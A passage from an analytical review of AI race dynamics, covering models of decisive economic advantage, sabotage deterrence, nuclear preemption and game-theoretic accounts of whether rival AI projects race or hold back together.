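Kokotajlo replied, as in his 2019 essay, that diffusion would speed up less than invention. If AI made progress 100 times as fast, human engineers in other countries would still take months to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Like Bostrom, he expected fewer leaks once AIs did the research, and he thought better AI should make the leader's computers harder to hack. He thought even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it began the intelligence explosion months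 or years before others and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too. If AI makes inventing something 100 times faster, it should also make copying it about 100 times faster, since the copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo agreed this would hold if the AIs were equally good, but he was imagining followers whose AI was six months behind at a time when six months mattered enormously. Davidson accepted that such a lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, so German companies might be too slow to catch up.

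This left them disagreeing mainly about factories. Davidson pointed out that AI software would eventually stop improving so quickly, and the followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories still needed years to transform the economy, the followers could take part in most of that growth. Kokotajlo expected software progress and industrial growth to overlap, so the leader would already own more than half of the useful physical capital by the time its rivals' AI caught up. Davidson agreed that the leader would win in that case, but didn't know whether the stock of machines could start doubling every three months or less so soon. Neither had direct evidence, because nobody has yet built an economy of robots that make robots.

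### Making a temporary lead permanent

A leader might keep its position by taking resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have far more energy than all the others together. But Davidson isn't sure that a leader could take more than its share, because other countries might be able to insist that a country with 60 per cent of world output got only 60 per cent of the solar system.

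But even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose that a country has 90 per cent of world output for a few years because its technology is better. If there were no new resources to claim, the others would catch up once technology reached its limits. But if the country claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources during those years, the others would still have only a tenth of them after matching its technology. This is how 20 months could be decisive in the earlier example.

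A single company would find all this much harder. Davidson thinks it would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion worth. If it somehow began with $1 trillion and doubled this every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But he originally guessed that the first doublings would take about a year each. At that rate, passing $400 trillion would take more than eight and a half years, even if nobody else built anything. The company would also have to keep its monopoly and fend off its own government throughout.

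Davidson called this outcome plausible but unlikely. He now considers it more plausible, because he thinks he should have assumed the better AI that would exist at the end of a software explosion, which might build factories faster. A company would have one advantage over a country, since it could refuse any sale that helped its rivals.

### A model of economic dominance

Davidson's equation omits copying, scarce chips and slow investment. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, includes them in a model of two economies, a leader and a follower. Sytsma calls an advantage decisive if economic forces make it keep growing faster than the follower can respond.

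The model tracks gaps in four things: the quality of each side's AI, how widely it uses that AI, its hardware for running AI, and its other capital, such as buildings and machinery. Sytsma measures the gaps as logarithms, so zero means that the two sides are equal. The income gap is

income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

where deployment means how widely a country uses AI. Once the leader's initial head start is over, and if hardware is plentiful, the technology gap x and the deployment gap z change like this:

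dx/dt = λx x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λz z

λx and λz show what each gap would do on its own. They are negative if copying and catch-up investment would close it. β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. Both gaps eventually close if

λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ

For the follower to catch up, the forces that close the gaps have to be stronger than the tendency of each gap to widen the other. In one of Sytsma's examples, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of the λs is 0.0625, well above βρ, which is 0.005, so the follower catches up. In another, both λs are −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. Each gap would close on its own, but both grow because the product of the λs is 0.04, far less than βρ, which is 0.81.

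If hardware is scarce, a country can't use more AI than its chips can run, and the leader's extra income matters more because it can buy more chips. Sytsma combines plentiful or scarce hardware with fast or slow investment to get four cases:

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | Better AI and wider use reinforce each other, and income responds quickly | The gap grows if the leader's income buys hardware fast enough |
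| Slow investment | The same gaps grow or shrink, but income responds later | The gap can build up gradually through income, hardware and use |

Slow investment gives the follower more time, but when hardware is plentiful, slow investment can't make a growing gap shrink. Scarce hardware can slow the leader down, but it can also protect the leader if the follower can't afford the hardware it needs.

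Sytsma defines an intelligence explosion as a situation where λx is above zero, so that the technology gap feeds its own growth. This is roughly equivalent to f exceeding d in the earlier equation for self-improvement and imitation. This definition is narrower than the usual one, because λx could be negative even in an explosion that all the rivals shared.

Sytsma's central finding is that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. Its sufficiency follows algebraically from his definition. He always makes λz negative, so a positive λx makes their product negative, and the condition for catching up can't hold. The finding that an explosion isn't necessary is more informative, because it means a leader could pull away through use and investment even while its technology was leaking to others.

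### How often the leader won

Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, investment was either fast or slow, and each run covered 20 years. He counted how often the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower:

| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
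|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The leader reached a hundredfold advantage in 51 per cent of all runs. In another 28 per cent the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer. In the remaining 21 per cent the follower was catching up. A longer head start made extreme dominance more common, but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

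A hundredfold gap in income is extreme. A leader that spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income on it every year.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. In 80 others, the gap arose mainly because the leader reinvested its income in hardware, and in the last two, mainly because wider use improved the AI. In runs with an explosion, the gap took about ten years on average to reach that size, and in the others it usually took longer.

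The 51 per cent depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx (−0.30 to 0.50) and isn't a forecast. About five-eighths of that range is above zero, so roughly 2,500 of the runs contained an intelligence explosion by construction. The leader gained a hundredfold advantage in about 78 per cent of those runs, but in only about 5 per cent of the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion. Someone who used the same model but put the chance of an explosion at one in five would expect a hundredfold advantage about 20 per cent of the time.

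Sytsma took the top of the range from Eth and Davidson's work on software and assumed, without data, that a quarter of the leader's speed-up would survive copying. The model therefore helps work out what follows if self-improvement is faster than imitation, but it is much less useful for predicting whether it will be.

He also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have occurred:

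| Response | With an explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

When strong denial began earlier, it prevented about a quarter of the cases with an explosion. The last column comes from only about 80 runs, so its exact figures aren't reliable. The model also doesn't explain how a country with a fifth of the leader's income would impose strong denial on it. A follower might do so if it or its allies controlled something the leader couldn't replace, such as ASML's machines.

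Several other assumptions favour dominance. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, although he shows that relaxing this wouldn't necessarily prevent a decisive advantage. He also keeps the strength of copying constant, even though a follower that is further behind has more to copy. He notes that if copying got stronger as the gap widened, the gap could eventually stop growing, though it would still be very large. The model assumes that nobody loses control of the AI. It leaves out trade in goods, and therefore Davidson's German factories, as well as alliances and war. Sytsma stresses that a rich leader can't necessarily coerce anyone.

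### Sabotage

A rival that expected to lose might attack before the leader finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using this threat as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If any state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try. The rivals could start by secretly interfering with the project, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

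The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. The saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

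Rivals would have to notice the project in time. Like Katzke and Futerman, Hendrycks and Khoja think large data centres are hard to hide, and they add that security at most AI companies is lax. But rivals can't tell from above whether a data centre's chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next AI. David Abecassis, a critic of Hendrycks and Khoja, thinks fully automated AI research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that most projections give months to years. If superintelligence took three months, a rival that needed two months to detect the project and another two to agree on an attack would act too late.

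MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that any such plan depends on there being some level of AI progress that others can detect and interrupt before it is too late. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that security must be strong enough to keep the AI away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere.

A state also needs to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AIs build the next generation by themselves. This line is clear in principle, but companies are automating their research gradually. Even Anthropic can only estimate how much of its research Claude leads, and a foreign intelligence agency would have to tell whether AI was leading 90 per cent of a company's research or all of it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that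 a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

Even a clear and believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state from continuing its project. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues that stopping a project is about as bad for a state as having a rival destroy it, since it loses the project either way. Suppose success is worth 100 and sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of working. A state that stops gets nothing, while one that continues can expect 20. To deter it, a failed attempt would have to bring further losses of at least 25, perhaps through wider attacks or sanctions. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still be useful, because the state would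 have to spend heavily on protecting the project and would reveal its intentions by doing so.

That protection could make a war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Rehman and colleagues also worry that a state might attack too early because of bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect clear warnings, limited first steps and inspections to reduce the dangers. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that states would stop at the limited steps in a real crisis.

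Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is more sceptical of the idea. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when they are only months apart. If they are right, neither country would have such a strong reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a few months into an overwhelming lead, so the disagreement depends on how fast self-improvement would be.

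Sabotage seems better suited to delaying a leader than to stopping it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the losers

A state that failed to stop the leader might still have nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a state would have to gain before a first strike was worth the risk:

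V = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

V is the gain, π is the chance that the strike destroys all the enemy's weapons before the enemy can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the attacker's loss from the attack itself. Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10.

| Chance of disarming the enemy | Gain needed to justify attacking |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,020 |
| 90% | 122 |
| 99% | 20 |

If conquest were worth 100, an attacker would hold back at 90 per cent but attack at 99. Deterrence could therefore survive large improvements in the leader's weapons and then fail suddenly.

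A leader would find it difficult to reach a 99 per cent chance of stopping every enemy warhead by destroying them one at a time. If the enemy has 200 and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of surviving and getting through, the chance of stopping them all is only 13 per cent. Raising that to even 90 per cent would require cutting each warhead's chance of getting through to about one in 1,900. The leader also couldn't rehearse the attack under real conditions, so it could never be sure of its estimate.

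But the warheads might not be independent, because they all rely on the same people, computers and communications for launch. Rendall and colleagues note that AI could threaten this command system through cyberattacks. One successful attack might disable the whole arsenal. Letting AI launch the weapons automatically would make retaliation more certain but might start a war by mistake.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that whoever builds AGI and keeps control of it will dominate in every field, so the loser has no credible way to retaliate. That may eventually be true of a superintelligence, but it is unlikely to be true on the first day, because the leader would still have to find its rival's nuclear-armed submarines and build missile interceptors. Until then, nuclear weapons would probably still deter a direct attack, unless the leader could disable the rival's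 command system with software alone.

Nuclear weapons would be much less useful against a leader that outgrew its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state overwhelms its rivals without overcoming their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it overcomes those too. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but not so easily to stop another country's economy from doubling every year or its robots from mining asteroids. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and couldn't make either threat.

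### How laggards could catch up

Countries that fell behind would have more influence if they acted together. Davidson's argument about trade implies that a group with more than half of the world's output could outgrow a leader that stayed outside it, if the group also had good enough AI. Countries with essential machines, minerals or factories could trade them for technology and a share of the profits, and would get better terms if at least two AI companies competed for these resources. They could also tax whatever those companies produced on their territory.

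Bargaining of this kind would have to start early, because ASML's machines are valuable while the leader can't make its own, and a superintelligent AI might eventually design a replacement. Sytsma likewise found that a follower gained more from acting early than from acting forcefully later.

Poor countries would face a further obstacle, because low wages make automation less profitable. A robot that costs $40,000 a year to own and run pays for itself where workers earn $40,000. If its cost halves every three years, it will be about ten years before the robot also pays for itself where workers earn $4,000. A ten-year lag might mean a modest gap at today's growth rates, but an enormous one if rich economies were doubling every year or two. The Industrial Revolution is a discouraging precedent. Around 1800, income per person was roughly five times as high in Britain as in Mali, and it is now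 about 25 times as high.

Japan and South Korea show that catching up is possible, and a large gap could close fast once the leader's advantages stopped reinforcing themselves. In Sytsma's model, a λ of −0.14 halves the logarithm of a gap about every five years. If an entire hundredfold income gap closed at that rate, the leader would be ten times as rich as the follower after five years, about three times as rich after ten and a third richer after 20. To catch up, the follower would need access to the technology and enough energy and materials to use it. If the leader had already claimed most of the solar system, the follower could copy every machine the leader had and remain far poorer.

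## What kind of game the race is

The further behind the loser would fall, the more each project risks by holding back. Whether that risk leads both projects to race depends on the payoffs, which can produce a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or a game in which neither has any reason to race.

### One race, three games

An invented example shows how a small change can make the race a different kind of game. Two equally capable projects each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back or race. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 95 per cent if both hold back, 80 per cent if one races and 70 per cent if both do. A project that races alone has an 80 per cent chance of winning. If both race or both hold back, each has a 50 per cent chance.

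A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 0, coming second is as good as coming first, and if W is 1, the loser gets nothing. Each project's payoff is then

payoff = chance of avoiding catastrophe × (1 − W × chance of losing)

| W | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
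| 1 | 0.475 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.35 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.736 | 0.544 | 0.56 | Assurance game |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.595 | Holding back is best regardless |

When W is 1, a project gets more by racing whether its rival holds back (0.64 against 0.475) or races (0.35 against 0.16). Both therefore race and get 0.35 each, although each would have got 0.475 if both had held back.

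When W is 0.4, a project does best to copy its rival, so it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the rival will. When W is 0.45, that chance must be more than about 79 per cent. An assurance game can therefore still end in a race, even though both projects would have preferred to go slowly.

The prisoner's dilemma begins when W is above about 0.48, and holding back is best whatever the rival does when W is below about 0.34. The rows of the table differ only in what happens to the loser, while the technology, the odds and the dangers stay the same. Credible sharing can therefore remove the reason to race as well as compensate the loser.

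If the prize is fixed and both projects value every unit equally, the winner would have to share about 34 per cent of it to turn the prisoner's dilemma in the top row into an assurance game, and about 40 per cent to make holding back the best choice whatever the rival does. With logarithmic utility and a prize of a million units, sharing about 1,400 units would be enough to create an assurance game. But the eventual loser has to believe, before the race is over, that the winner will share. Money also won't lower W much for a government that mainly fears being at a rival's mercy.

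### How a close rival lowers safety

In the example, a project either races or doesn't, but a real project can skip a few tests or nearly all of them. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each team choose a safety level from 0 to 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Each team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. For each team, a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0. They call e "enmity", and it corresponds to W.

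Suppose there are two teams and both know how skilled the other is. The leader is ahead by D in skill and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − D, which gives it a payoff of almost s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The follower will therefore overtake if

s − D > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > D ÷ e

The leader can prevent this by cutting its safety to D ÷ e. If D ÷ e is 1 or more, the leader can stay completely safe and still win. Armstrong and his co-authors give this result for teams with full information.

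If D is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower could then win only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2, the same as it gets by letting the leader win. If the leader had stayed completely safe, the follower would have overtaken it at a safety of almost 0.8. So the more skilled team wins, but with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

Doubling the lead would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that a long lead is safer than a close race. Halving the enmity would also raise it to 0.8. Rivals can reduce enmity together, but only one of them can have a longer lead.

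### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average danger when nature hands out skill at random, between 0 and a maximum they call μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. They considered teams that know nobody's skill (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With e at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

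| | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, two teams | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1, five teams | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| μ = 4, two teams | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| μ = 4, five teams | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

(The zeros depend on the assumption that a team can make its AI perfectly safe if it takes enough care.)

Adding teams to the race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. Then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five teams than the best of two.

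More surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about their own skill or their rivals'. A team that can't tell where it stands has only a small chance of changing the result by cutting a little safety, but one that can see a rival just behind knows that the cut may decide the race. This doesn't necessarily count against letting inspectors into projects, because inspectors could check whether a rival is keeping a promise rather than how skilled it is, and the model doesn't include promises. Armstrong and his co-authors also note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

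A different model also suggests the opposite about skill. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and finds that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

*Racing to the Precipice* models the race as a one-shot game. Each team chooses its level of safety once, so no team can learn from an accident, punish a rival for skipping tests, or slow down after seeing the rival do so. The model also has no timeline, so a leader can't use three months of its lead for safety work and then check again how close the follower is.

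The model makes other simplifications that matter as much. It assumes that only the winner's safety affects the risk of disaster, that every team has the same enmity towards every other, and that losing to a rival is never worse than a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts the model to a winner that shares its gains, and allows for disasters that do great damage without destroying everything.

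### When the shared danger outweighs the prize

The simplest of the later models comes from the research organisation RAND. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than half, of being first. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c.

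If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, of the kind that other writers call an assurance game, if c is larger. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the dividing line is at 24. Raising B to 60 would cut it to 12, so sharing changes the game here as well.

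Despite its title, the report doesn't find that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman call the race a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds shared risks that accumulate and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation.

In Abraham and her co-authors' basic model, one country accelerating is enough to bring the whole cost c. Joining a rival that has already accelerated adds no danger, so holding back can't be the best choice both when the rival accelerates and when it doesn't. In the invented example it can be, because a second racer reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80 to 70 per cent.

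If a second racer added far more danger, the race could become yet another kind of game. If two racers had only a 40 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and W was 0.6, each project would get 0.665 if both held back, 0.704 by racing alone, 0.416 by holding back alone and 0.28 if both raced. Each would want to race, but only if the other didn't. This is the game of chicken, in which a project gains by convincing the other that it won't stop. Abraham and colleagues think chicken is unrealistic for AGI, but in all the conditions they examine, two racers are as dangerous as one. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger.

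The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a rule that needs only two numbers. Holding back here means that nobody builds superintelligence, which is worth 0. Building it alone is worth 1 if it goes well and −k if it ends in doom. With a probability p of doom, building alone pays only if (1 − p) − pk is above zero. The race therefore stops being a prisoner's dilemma once p exceeds

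1 ÷ (1 + k)

If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent risk of doom is enough to cancel out the expected gain from winning. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1 per cent risk is enough.

The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose, because nobody loses if nobody builds. The rule therefore suits a moratorium but not an agreement to develop AI carefully, under which somebody would still win. The value of k also depends on the decision-maker. A commenter pointed out that a leader who hoped superintelligence would save him from dying of old age might put an enormous value on getting it soon.

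### When a moratorium is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds unequal rivals and an uncertain contest. Each of two states chooses to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, and one that pauses and wins has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1. If the winner loses control, both states lose C, which can be larger than 1.

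If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C > W × L × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) ÷ (1 − s) − 1

Here e is the mathematical constant, and s, the chance that a racing winner keeps control, is 0.85. L is the state's chance of losing if both sides make the same choice, and σ measures how unpredictable the contest is. When σ is small, a slight advantage nearly decides who wins. A state that races against an equally matched rival that pauses wins 82 per cent of the time if σ is 0.1, but only 68 per cent if σ is 0.2.

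Putting equal rivals into this formula, and into a similar one for a state whose rival is racing, gives these thresholds:

| W | σ | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best regardless if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Even if the winner takes everything, two equal states can sustain a mutual pause if they consider loss of control at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. But if they consider it less than 8.9 times as bad, they also have to trust each other. Diplomacy could make the most difference in this wide range between 1.6 and 8.9.

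Unequal states can end up in what Roussel and his co-authors call "subversion", where the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, W is 1, σ is 0.1 and C is 2. The laggard does best to race, because that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The leader could win more often by racing too, but that would raise the overall chance of catastrophe from about 6 to 15 per cent, so it does best to pause. It accepts some risk of defeat because it fears a catastrophe more, whereas the leader in *Racing to the Precipice* cuts its safety to keep the follower behind.

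The figure of 15 per cent is weakly supported. It draws on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Those answers are opinions about AI in general and don't measure how much racing adds to the risk. Two of the seven co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. That is a reason to look closely at the chosen numbers, though not to doubt the algebra.

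Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. In their model, though, the outcome depends on what the decision-makers believe. In 2026 the American president called the companies' warnings a hoax, so public concern had not produced agreement in Washington about the risk.

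### When the rival is already racing

Roussel and his co-authors find that restraint is easier when the potential catastrophe is worse, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that the severity of the catastrophe makes no difference.

Firms usually delay a risky investment that they can't reverse, because waiting lets them learn more. In this model, safety also improves with research time. But a project that waits may see its rival deploy first. If the AI is worth V, is safe with probability π and costs I to deploy, and ruin would cost each side R, then

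first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)R − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)R

where S is the follower's share of the prize. The expected cost of ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a project compares them. It should deploy first if V is above I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8, R is 1,000 and the follower gets nothing. A project will rush to deploy as soon as the AI is worth 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 262.5. The paper calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region". If R doubles to 2,000, the upper figure rises to 512.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5. A greater danger therefore widens the range in which both projects rush to deploy despite a negative expected value, and it deters neither of them.

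Prize-sharing can eliminate this region, but the follower would need nearly half the prize, about 49 per cent with the original numbers. A penalty on the deployer alone would also help, because it wouldn't cancel out.

All this depends on the assumption that if a project waits, its rival will deploy at once, with the same chance of disaster. If both instead waited until π reached 0.95, each project's expected loss from ruin would fall from 200 to 50, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. The paper acknowledges that it treats the rival's acceleration as given, whereas Abraham and her co-authors let countries choose before the race has begun. The same cancellation happens in their model whenever the rival accelerates, and both models imply that a country should race against a rival that is certain to race.

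The effect of a serious but survivable AI accident also depends on which model applies. Roussel's model suggests that a moratorium could become stable if the accident convinced both governments that C was higher. In the preemption model, the accident wouldn't slow the race unless it led to new penalties or sharing.

It might even speed up deployment, because each project may believe its own AI is safer than its rival's, though at most one can be right. If a project thinks its own AI has an 82 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80 per cent chance, deploying first seems to save 0.02 × R. With R at 1,000, that saving is 20, twice the cost of deployment, so the project would deploy even an AI with no economic value. The paper calls this the "saviour premium" and identifies the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

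### When more firms join

Most of these models have only two players. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry in which each firm splits its resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed, which raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives.

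A simpler contest than theirs, in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed, suggests why. The more equal rivals a firm has, the more it raises its chance of winning, in percentage terms, by going faster. A monopolist can't raise its chance at all. Going 1 per cent faster raises a firm's chance by about 0.5 per cent if it has one equal rival, and by about 0.9 per cent if it has nine.

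Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that beyond a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda gave the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) an explanation much like the preemption model's: a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Above that critical number of firms, they also make AGI more dangerous, but with fewer firms they can make it safer, because a well-supplied firm can pursue both speed and safety. A government that restricted chips in an industry of two or three firms might therefore increase the risk it wanted to reduce.

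In the model, a firm also has a reason to slow down alone. Speed is a matter of degree, and if a firm can credibly commit to caution, its competitors slow down too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma one side's restraint doesn't change the other's best choice. A cautious public project could also lead firms to slow down. Mergers would reduce the pressure to race, but they would concentrate power, which was Forethought's main objection to a single Western project.

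### Which inputs anyone can measure

Six inputs do most of the work in these models. Some are open to measurement, at least in principle.

| Input | Racing is more attractive when | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the projects | They are close | Test scores, though these usually leave out unreleased models |
| Speed gained by cutting safety | The gain is large | Company records of how long each safety test delayed a model |
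| Winner's advantage | The loser gets little | Contracts and shareholdings show part of it, but military consequences are guesswork |
| Danger added by racing | Each extra racer adds little | Near misses and expert opinion, but no record of catastrophes |
| Cost of catastrophe compared with losing | Leaders think the two are similar | Leaders' statements and past choices |
| The rival's expected choice | The rival seems likely to race | Inspections and past conduct |

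The speed gained by cutting safety may be the easiest of these to estimate, and it deserves more attention than it gets. If a full set of tests delays a model by two weeks, skipping them gains very little when the nearest rival is six months behind, but could decide who is first when the rival is ten days behind.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took account of what their opponent had just done and were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind. This fits the laggard's behaviour in Roussel's model and suggests that safety depends on competition as well as on people's appetite for risk. However, the participants weren't running governments or companies, and nobody's survival was at stake.

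The inputs that are hardest to measure can by themselves determine which game the race is. In the invented example with W at 0.4, lowering the chance of avoiding catastrophe when both hold back from 95 to 90 per cent cuts the payoff from mutual restraint to 0.72. Racing alone still yields 0.736, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. No survey or test can estimate that chance to within five percentage points, so the evidence cannot support certainty about which game the United States and China are playing.

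The two projects may disagree about which game they are playing. If one believes that W is 1 and the other that it is 0.3, the first will race and the second will hold back, whatever the other does. Persuading the first that losing would be bearable might then do more good than asking it to be responsible.

Talking to a rival won't necessarily reveal which game it thinks it is in. With W at 0.4, a project that has decided to race gets 0.736 if its rival holds back and 0.56 if its rival races. It therefore has good reason to promise to hold back, in the hope that its rival will do so, and a project that meant to keep its promise would say the same thing.

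## Whether rivals can hold back together

A project can learn more from a rival's actions than from its promises, if it sees those actions soon enough to respond. One-shot models of the race leave this out, so they can't show whether one firm's decision to stop would lead another to stop.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what makes such an agreement so hard.

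### When stopping is final

The two firms in the model develop AI at the same speed until they stop, and neither can start again. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. Advancing whichever technology is ahead risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

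Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm's own progress raises its profits by 40 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 30 per cent a year. The risk of disaster starts at 10 per cent a year and doubles every year. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by only 10 per cent a year, which isn't worth the risk. If the firms could sign a binding contract, they would agree to stop immediately.

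Without a contract, a firm that stops early falls behind. If A stops after one year, when the risk has reached 20 per cent, B carries on, because B's profits now grow by 40 per cent a year. After two years the risk has reached 40 per cent and B has nothing to gain by going on alone, so if A stops, B stops too. A can predict this, so both firms stop at that point. By then there is a 35 per cent chance that the disaster has already happened.

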